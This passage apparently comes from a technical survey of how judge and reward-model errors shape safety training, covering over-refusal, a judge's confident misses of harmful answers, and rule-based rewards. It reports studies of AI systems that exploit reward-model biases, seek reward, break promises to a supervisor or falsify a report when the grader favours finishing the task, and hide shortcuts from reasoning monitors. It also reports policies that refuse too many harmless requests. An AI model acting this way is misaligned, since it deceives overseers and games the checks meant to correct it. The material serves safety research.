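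Deployed models also refuse too often on particular topics. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 requests from a cybersecurity competition in which students defend computer systems. Leading models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused most often when asked to make systems harder to attack (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%). Nobody has traced these refusals to a judge's errors, and training data like those in Xue and colleagues' experiment could also cause them.

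Researchers could test whether a judge causes refusals by repeating the twelve-verdict experiment in safety training. They would change a safety judge's verdicts on harmless answers about one topic, such as malware analysis, then compare how often models trained with the original and changed verdicts refuse new requests on that topic.

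## Safety judges that miss harm with high confidence

The strict judges in the trivia experiments rejected too many good answers. A safety judge can also make the opposite error and pass harmful answers, which rewards the policy for harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied this error by using the output of a ready-made commercial judge directly as the reward. Most of the policies they trained became much safer, but the judge confidently passed a growing share of the harm that remained.

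### A judge that returns a probability

Jev is a model from TypeSafe that entered early access in September 2026. Developers send it a text and a question, and it returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any text, as TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* explains. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev's architecture and training data are not public. Lee and colleagues gave Jev a user's request and the policy's answer, and asked whether the answer meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. Judging the 76,800 answers in a training run cost about two US dollars, and the team did not need to train a reward model.

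A cheap judge gets some hard cases wrong, so developers may pair it with a stronger one. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the judge's confidence is

$$c = \max(p,\; 1-p)$$

Verdicts with $c$ at or above a threshold $\tau$ stand, and the rest go to the stronger judge. With $\tau = 0.93$, Jev decides alone when $p$ is below 0.07 or at least 0.93. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues used the same idea in RLHF and found that sending uncertain comparisons to a strong judge worked better than sending random ones at the same cost. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a threshold of 0.9 would send 1,106 of 4,850 items (23%) to the stronger judge.

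Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge works only if the weaker judge is uncertain when it is wrong, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for such judges to have well-calibrated uncertainty. Lee and colleagues define a *confident miss* as a harmful answer that the weaker judge passes with confidence of at least $\tau$, which means the stronger judge never checks it.

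### Errors found before training

The team set Jev's confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of its confident verdicts on 100 labelled answers were right. They then tested Jev on 1,609 other answers from WildGuardTest, a public set with human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11.2%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones.

The 95% rule did not prevent this because it counts all confident verdicts, and most of those concern harmless answers. Thirty errors in about 1,300 confident verdicts is an error rate of only 2.3%. Jev's probabilities were also well calibrated on this set, differing from the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average. A judge can therefore be well calibrated overall and still confidently miss one in nine harmful answers.

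A stricter threshold shrinks the blind spot, but at a price:

| Answers sent to the second judge | Confident misses | Share of harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% ($\tau = 0.93$) | 30 | 11.2% |
| 30% | 15 | 5.6% |
| 63% ($\tau = 0.99$) | about 5 | 1.9% |

Moving from the second row to the third sends roughly 530 more answers to the second judge, including ten harmful ones that the first judge missed. This helps only if the second judge recognises those ten as harmful.

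Another safety judge may well miss many of the same harmful answers. Lee and colleagues ran two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, on the same answers as Jev, with thresholds set so that each would also send 19.4% of them to a second judge. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 29 harmful answers and WildGuard missed 33. Llama-Guard-3 shared 15 of Jev's 30 misses and WildGuard shared 16. If the errors were independent, the expected overlaps would be about 3 and 4. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts and found that they miss harm more readily than they raise false alarms.

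Large language models used as judges share errors with Jev on other tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev and three language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if errors were independent. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with an expected rate of less than 0.1% if errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models, so paying for a better second judge does not guarantee independent errors.

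### The share and the amount of passed harm

A confident miss earns a reward of at least 0.93 out of 1, so training could push a policy towards answers of that kind. To find out whether it did, Lee and colleagues had two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, label the policy's answers. These reference judges had no influence on the reward. The team counted the answers to harmful prompts that a reference judge called harmful and the training judge confidently passed, and turned the count into two rates:

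- The *share* of passed harm divides it by the number of harmful answers.
- The *amount* of passed harm divides it by the number of all answers to harmful prompts.

These invented counts, each for 1,000 answers to harmful prompts, show why both are needed:

| | Harmful answers | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Late, policy A | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.6% |
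| Late, policy B | 80 | 24 | 30% | 2.4% |

With policy A, training cut the harmful answers that the judge flags or scores as uncertain from 85 to 24, and those it passes by a smaller proportion, from 15 to 6. Lee and colleagues call this *concentration*. With policy B, the number of harmful answers that the judge passes rose, which they call *escape*. In both cases the total number of harmful answers fell and the share that the judge passes rose, so only the number it passes distinguishes them.

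Their test compares the amount in the first 50 training steps with the amount in steps 150 to 299. A run passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely below zero and fails if it lies entirely above. If the interval includes zero, people have to check the run.

### What happened in training

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The reward on harmful prompts was $1-p$. On all other prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was a refusal, and some runs added Jev's helpfulness score.

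The amount of passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. However, the share of harmful answers that passed rose in nine of the runs. In one Llama run, harmful answers fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all answers to harmful prompts, and harmful answers that passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. The share of harmful answers that passed therefore rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. When harm was measured by gpt-oss instead, the amount of passed harm fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

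The team also trained Llama twice with a yes/no version of the same judge, which gave a reward of 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other, so both failed the test. On medical and mental-health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful ones, it rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. On the rest it rose by only 1.1 and 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. However, the change on the health prompts was not significant when measured with gpt-oss.

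The benchmarks for the final Llama policies look different. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with 300 harmful requests, OR-Bench-Hard how often it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, and AlpacaEval how often a judge prefers its answers to the original model's. Each cell gives the results of two runs:

| Reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | AlpacaEval win rate |
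|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Yes/no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

The yes/no reward lowered attack success on HarmBench by more than 40%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have accepted it. The best reward lowered attack success from 0.287 to at most 0.033 and also improved ordinary answers.

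That figure describes the last checkpoint, and results varied considerably during training. One of the two best runs was at 11.0% a hundred steps earlier, while the probability run that ended at 15.3% had been at 1.3%. Some of the safety gain also came from refusing more. With the helpfulness score, the attack success rate against Qwen fell from 24.0% to 2.7% in one run, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 17.9% to 70.2%.

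HarmBench's scores also come from a classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked this classifier and others against 6,642 human labels and found them often close to chance on answers produced under attack, with many false alarms that inflate measured attack success. People labelled only answers that an automated judge had flagged, so the audit gives little evidence about harm that classifiers miss. If HarmBench's classifier misses the same harm as Jev, the true figures after training are worse than those in the table.

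### Why the probability worked better than a yes or no

GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If each of $G$ answers independently gets a reward of 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, the chance that all of them get the same reward is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

For $q = 0.9$ and $G = 8$ this is 43%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the rate across a set of prompts is at least as high as the formula gives for the average $q$, because some prompts nearly always get the same verdict. In the yes/no runs of Lee and colleagues, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave no learning signal, compared with 70–75% for Llama with the plain probability. The 70–75% is probably still high because Jev rounds to two decimals and never goes below 0.01, so eight flat refusals can easily get the same score.

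The lost groups may include the most important ones here, those with a harmful answer that the judge confidently misses. Suppose Jev gives seven refusals a harm probability of 0.01 and such an answer 0.06. The yes/no reward is 1 for all eight, so training does not discourage the harmful answer. If the reward is instead one minus the harm probability, the refusals get 0.99 and the harmful answer gets 0.94. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this small gap puts the harmful answer about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and training strongly discourages it. The probability reward can therefore correct an answer that the judge passes, as long as the judge rates it even slightly riskier than a refusal. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the falling amounts.

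*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar loss of information in a task where models locate objects in images. Models trained with a yes/no reward did as well as those trained with a graded reward when judged by standards up to the yes/no reward's cut-off, but did worse by stricter standards.

A judge's probability is still an unreliable reward if the judge is inaccurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that graded rewards preserve the learning signal but can be gamed when they measure something other than the goal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on mathematics with a judge's probability as the reward. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 57% of answers to new problems at first and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. More accurate judges were exploited less.

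Lee and colleagues saw a hint of this when they replaced Jev with WildGuard and kept the probability reward. By gpt-oss's labels, the amount of passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Qwen3Guard's labels showed no significant change, and marked only 18 of the 310 late answers behind that rise as unsafe. So the good results are specific to Jev's probability, and the evidence against yes/no rewards comes mainly from two runs with one model. Yes/no verdicts from another judge, gpt-4o-mini, produced no significant rise on Llama and a slight fall on Qwen.

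### What people found in the passed answers

Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two probability runs on Llama. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 8 of these 60 had a final human label of "harmful" (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The reference judges therefore overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

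The reference judges can also undercount harmful answers. Two more were among the 98 answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had called safe. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, only 0.1% of the answers that both judges called safe were harmful, but such answers make up nearly everything the policy writes. By a rough calculation, about 0.1% of all answers to harmful prompts were confident misses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe and people confirmed as harmful, and about as many were misses that Qwen3Guard called safe. Each estimate rests on two answers.

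The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.21, where 1 is perfect, and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. If one annotator's vote were enough, a third of the 60 flagged answers would count as harmful. Such disagreement is common with partly compliant answers. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters settled on a clear label for only 132 of 240 answers, although that sample was chosen to include many disputed cases.

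Ten answers that had passed with high confidence were ultimately labelled harmful in the audit. The second judge used in training, gpt-4o-mini, flagged none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the same single answer. Among answers where Jev was uncertain, gpt-4o-mini flagged 7 of the 9 harmful ones but also 58.1% of the harmless ones. Using it in training raised Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 49.7% and 39.3% without a clear gain in safety.

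The evidence better supports the view that an imperfect judge made these policies much safer than the view that they learned to get around it. The judge passed fewer harmful answers, and human reviewers found few of them. But the judge still had its blind spot, and stronger judges shared most of it. Even two harmful answers per thousand dangerous requests could matter a great deal for a chatbot with many users, especially if they cluster in one subject. The yes/no runs did worst on health, but the audit included only 34 health-related answers, too few to check that subject.

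### Validating a judge, and validating it again

Lee and colleagues turned their checks into a procedure with four stages:

| Stage | Check | Result with Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Fix the questions and choose the threshold on labelled answers | Threshold of 0.93 |
| Offline | Count confident misses and false alarms, and compare with other classifiers | 30 misses, no false alarms |
| During training | Test whether the amount of passed harm falls | Probability: 7 runs pass, 4 need an audit. Yes/no: both fail |
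| Human audit | Have people label answers that the judge passed | 8 of 60 flagged passes harmful |

The third stage needs judges other than the one that gives the reward. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, retrained a small model on corrections to math answers that a larger model had rejected. In a single run, the error rate computed from the larger model's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

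One outside judge may not be enough. In the over-refusal experiment from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the final policy's answers safe, but a large language model rated only 86.5% of them safe. Lee and colleagues therefore use two reference judges and have people audit a run if the second judge finds a significant rise.

Commercial judges also change. When TypeSafe released a new version of Jev, the team rescored all 4,324 offline answers for 14 cents. The new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30 and still no confident false alarms. It gave the same verdict as the old version on 98.2–99.3% of answers, depending on the dataset. Some of the differences may be noise, since *Typed Decision Models* cites a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when Jev answered identical requests again.

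After the judge is updated, Lee and colleagues repeat the offline checks, check whether the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and repeat the training test with the new version. They keep the old threshold unless it fails. Choosing a new one would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration answers, leaving more of the judge's verdicts unchecked. A different judge has to go through all four stages.

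The procedure has had little testing. The team fixed only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from the same runs it then classified. It has tried the procedure on only one update, which changed almost nothing. The later stages also take more time and effort than the offline checks. Each training run takes about six hours on one processor, and two of the four probability runs that needed a human audit never got one.

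## Models that learn what their grader rewards

In the cases so far, the policy picked up a scorer's errors because training rewarded particular kinds of answer. ChatGPT's goblin habit spread without any aim of pleasing a grader, and "exploiting" a reward model meant only that the reward model's score rose while the gold score fell. But language models also learn about graders from text. Their pretraining data include papers on the flaws of reward models, and their training tasks often contain the tests that decide the reward. A model that had learned a general aim of doing whatever its grader rewards could exploit an error that training had never rewarded, if it knew about that error.

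### A model built to exploit reward-model biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers deliberately built such a model so that four teams of auditors could practise looking for a hidden aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and released the resulting model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

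Both teams first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, which the documents attribute to an Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to answers about sports that ask for the user's favourite team. They also give higher scores to Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers usually avoid. Most of the biases are harmless, but one is dangerous, because reward models supposedly give lower scores to health answers that advise seeing a doctor.

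The next stage trained the model to act on this information. Anthropic used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO. They sampled six answers to each prompt, and for four of these they told the model to maximise the reward model's score. A language model then counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited. They used the two answers with the highest counts as the preferred answers and the two with the lowest as the rejected ones. Because the count replaced a reward model's score, they did not need an actual reward model with these biases.

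One of the 52 biases was about admitting to the others, and the researchers handled it in a separate stage. Of the remaining 51, both teams held out five. The model had read about these five in the documents, but the researchers removed every example they could find in which one of them applied. If training had taught the model 46 separate habits, it should have had no new reason to exploit the other five.

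DPO increased the model's exploitation of both the held-out biases and the trained ones, which Sheshadri and colleagues tested with 100 questions for each of the five held-out biases and for each of five trained ones. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone also increased exploitation of the trained biases, but it reduced exploitation of the held-out ones to below its level before this stage. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied and the answer did not exploit it. Fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate those answers, whereas DPO trains it only on the difference between two answers.

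The held-out biases came from the same documents as the trained ones, so the model might have learned to follow the supposed Oxford study rather than to please reward models in general. In a test that better separates these explanations, the researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, and then asked about an unrelated article. The preference was attributed either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the researchers compared how often the answer followed it in each case. In Anthropic's model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

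The replication therefore confirms that exploitation can spread to other biases on the same list, but gives only weak support for a broader aim. Some evidence also comes from a feature inside the Llama model. It was active when the model added film recommendations, needless decimals and several other rewarded oddities, and when it processed the documents about reward models. But the same feature responds to chemistry terms in the original Llama model, so it doesn't clearly indicate an aim.

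In both experiments, the researchers supplied the information about the biases and selected answers that exploited them. The results show that a model can learn to exploit biases, but not how often models learn to do so in ordinary training.

### Does ordinary reinforcement learning have the same effect?

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, worked with OpenAI to look for such an aim in a model that nobody had designed to have one. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities such as coding, and the checkpoints had no safety training.

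*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), which summarises a study, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. *Reward hacking* is different and means getting a high score through a loophole. A model that always skips difficult software tests may have learned one narrow trick. The summary gives an example of broader behaviour from a late o3 checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4".

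Behaviour alone cannot reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the team changed the model's information about the grader. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic articles, memos and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a coding style $f$, such as single quotation marks, while another authority prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The team then measured how often each copy wrote in style $f$. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. For example, if the first copy uses single quotation marks in 70% of its outputs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other authority, and zero if it ignores both.

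The other authority is needed because a model might infer that its users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that an EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

The main experiment used 36 trained copies per checkpoint to cover three coding styles and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other authorities, with a posterior probability of almost 100%. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less. The grader's gains were clear on short Python problems, but on a set of ordinary programming exercises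 the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%.

### When honesty depends on the grader

The team repeated the experiment with honesty instead of quotation marks, which don't matter for safety. A model needed a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task. To get the access rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse.

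| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards finishing | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by almost 70 at the late one. Without any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often as it did with the set that led to more broken promises. The main effect was therefore to make it keep its promise when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

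To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The grader gap for one coding style, averaged over the three other authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's judgement that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The measure worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

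### Did the model reason more about its grader?

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended more on the grader, but its transcripts did not mention the grader more often. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, 30–32% of each checkpoint's transcripts discussed satisfying a grader, and 39–42% ended in an action aimed at the grader. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in the prompt instead of in training documents, the early checkpoint often followed them more than the late one.

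They attribute this mainly to *metagaming*, reasoning about tests and oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. The late checkpoint did more of it, and sometimes responded to a stated grader preference as if it were a trap. In a March 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI reported that by the end of the run this reasoning was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model was treating its situation as a test. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general. These explanations are plausible, but Højmark and colleagues concede that the prompt results would look much the same if reward-seeking had not increased, so the case for an increase depends on the experiments with training documents.

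Those experiments may also be flawed. The late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned the documents' content more often, so the checkpoint may simply have made more use of what it had learned. The grader gap still grew when the team kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the 14 tests this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The team has also not tested the grader against an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide. That test would show whether the late checkpoint merely responds more to anything associated with code.

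The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it provides little evidence about how a chatbot behaves after training against a reward model for harm. Safety training might have reduced the effect, but Højmark and colleagues think it might instead teach a reward-seeking model what safety graders reward.

Opinions also differ on how worrying reward-seeking is. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a common reaction to o3's reasoning, that the model was "just" seeking reward on the current task, and responds that "we can't tell what it is". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who co-wrote the study, doubts that today's incidents come from models with coherent long-term plans, but adds that a model with such a plan could behave the same way. Even if a model is seeking reward only on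 the current task, a good score on a safety test is weaker evidence if the model behaves well just because it has worked out what the test rewards.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it gave an answer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run that made this reasoning less informative. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less.

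Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

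If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer incriminating words. Someone who judged the training by those words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

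In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can produce without any penalty on reasoning.

The model could produce this result without intending to deceive its grader. If reasoning that contains certain words earns less reward, training makes those words rarer, just as a reward for playful metaphors made "goblin" more common. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google presents it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

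Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents at Anthropic similar to Google's mistake ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood warns that misleading reasoning can hide deliberate misbehaviour or make it look unintentional. If developers train later models on the affected model's reasoning, those models may inherit the problem even after the penalty is removed.

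## Written rules in place of preference labels

A preference label records which answer a person chose but not why. When the instructions leave something open, labellers follow their own habits, which the reward model then learns. In one OpenAI experiment, people ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some preferred answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help someone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* and note that fixing such mistakes often means collecting new labels. They propose writing rules for the wanted behaviour and having a language model check each answer against them during training.

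The use of written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and the rewritten answers become fine-tuning data. A model also compares pairs of answers under these principles, and its choices replace people's judgments of harm in the reward model's training data, though people still label helpfulness. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model, while a company needs to specify which requests to refuse and in what tone.

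### From a safety policy to yes/no statements

Rule Based Rewards starts from two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories, which in the experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then gives each category one of three response types:

- A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A *soft refusal*, used for people at risk of self-harm, also acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help.
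- *Comply* means answering in full. It covers harmless requests close to the border, such as classifying a hateful text.

The researchers broke these policies down into 21 yes/no statements about an answer, called *propositions*, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's morals or includes disallowed content. A language model, the grader, reads the conversation and a description of the policy with a few examples, and may reply only "yes" or "no". The probabilities it gives these two words are used to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating an answer against a whole policy.

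The researchers still labeled the propositions for 518 answers themselves, and they rewrote the grader's prompts by hand until its verdicts matched their labels well. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, was right 93.6% of the time on average. It was most accurate at detecting threatening language (99.6%) and least accurate at judging whether an answer fully complied with the request (82.9%).

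### Scoring one refusal by hand

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the model apologises, says it can't help and adds that the request is reprehensible. The rules for hard refusals require the apology and the statement of inability, but they also make the answer unacceptable because it includes moral criticism.

This simplified calculation uses three of the method's five answer classes. The grader probabilities are invented: 1 for the apology, 1 for the statement of inability, 0.9 for judgmental language and 0.01 for disallowed content. The weights come from a set that Mu and colleagues chose by hand for a side experiment.

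| Class | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 1 | 0.099 |
| Unacceptable | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | −1/3 | −0.297 |
| Disallowed content | 0.010 | −1 | −0.010 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.208** |

Without the moral criticism, the probability of judgmental language might fall to 0.02, and the score would rise to 0.95. Bomb-making instructions would score about −1.

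The rule score is then added to that of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The features $\phi_i$ are the probabilities of the propositions and classes, and the $w_i$ are their weights. If the helpfulness model scores both refusals 0.5 and the bomb instructions 3, the totals are 0.29 for the judgmental refusal, 1.45 for the plain one and 2.0 for the instructions. Training would then favour the instructions, even though the grader judged every answer correctly. Multiplying all the rule weights by ten changes the totals to about 10 for the plain refusal and −7 for the instructions.

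### Fitting the weights

To choose weights that suit a particular reward model, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 6,700 safety prompts. For a dangerous request, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. A model trained only for helpfulness wrote them to order, and the rules determined their ranking. For each pair in which answer $a$ ranks above answer $b$, the loss is

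$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. In the example with the original weights, the instructions score 0.55 higher than the plain refusal, so the loss is 1.55. Each response type has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts per type were enough. A developer who changes a rule can therefore rank the answers again and refit the weights without new preference labels, although a new proposition needs a tested grader prompt.

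Fitting the weights can also make up for some of the grader's mistakes. The second-largest grader was right only 10% of the time about whether a refusal contained extra content. Judgments that are nearly always wrong are still informative, because fitting can give them a weight of the opposite sign. Its average accuracy was 74.8%, yet the fitted reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in only 0.6% of comparisons for hard refusals. On requests that deserved a full answer, the error rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the largest grader and 33% for the smallest. Policies trained with smaller graders also refused more safe requests.

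Mu and colleagues compared fitted and hand-set weights on a medium-sized policy. (The headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped in their table of raw results, so the columns here follow their text.)

| Reward | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
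| Rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety labels | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

The weights set the balance between safety and over-refusal, much as the multiplier does in Safe RLHF, and someone still has to choose that balance.

### Safety and over-refusal compared with human labels

For the human-feedback baseline, annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. OpenAI added these ratings to its helpfulness data and trained a reward model in the usual way. Researchers judged the largest models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, classified answers to 790 prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

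| Training | Answers without disallowed content (human judges) | Safe requests answered (human judges) | Safe answers to flagged prompts (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The policy trained with rules scores 97.1, and the one trained on human labels scores 91.7. But the policy with no safety data also beats human labels, at 95.8, so a high score alone is weak evidence of safety. On the flagged prompts, the rule-trained policy gave unsafe answers about four times as often as the one trained on human labels.

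The first column also understates the risk from dangerous requests, because its percentages cover all 330 prompts and only 60 to 70 of those called for a refusal. The percentages imply that the rule-trained policy gave nine unsafe answers. If all nine were responses to prompts that called for a refusal, the policy complied with roughly one dangerous request in seven. Rules clearly reduced over-refusal, but the paper's description of the two methods as comparable in safety is generous.

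The first policy trained on the human baseline refused every safe request in the test. Annotators had been told to collect varied answers, but only a third of the safe prompts came with a poor answer that was a refusal, and the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the over-refusal even though safety data made up only 1% of the training data. The team partly fixed it by inserting refusals from a list of about 50 as bad answers to safe requests. Better data might have reduced over-refusal further. This gap in the data does not arise in the same way with rules, because the grader can penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one.

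### Deliberative alignment: rules the model has to recall

A policy trained with Rule Based Rewards receives only the scores and has to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the text of the rules to models that reason before answering. OpenAI used the method for its o-series, beginning with o1.

Training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The model is given safety-related requests and the relevant part of the safety policy, and writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. The same judge then provides a reward for reinforcement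 learning.

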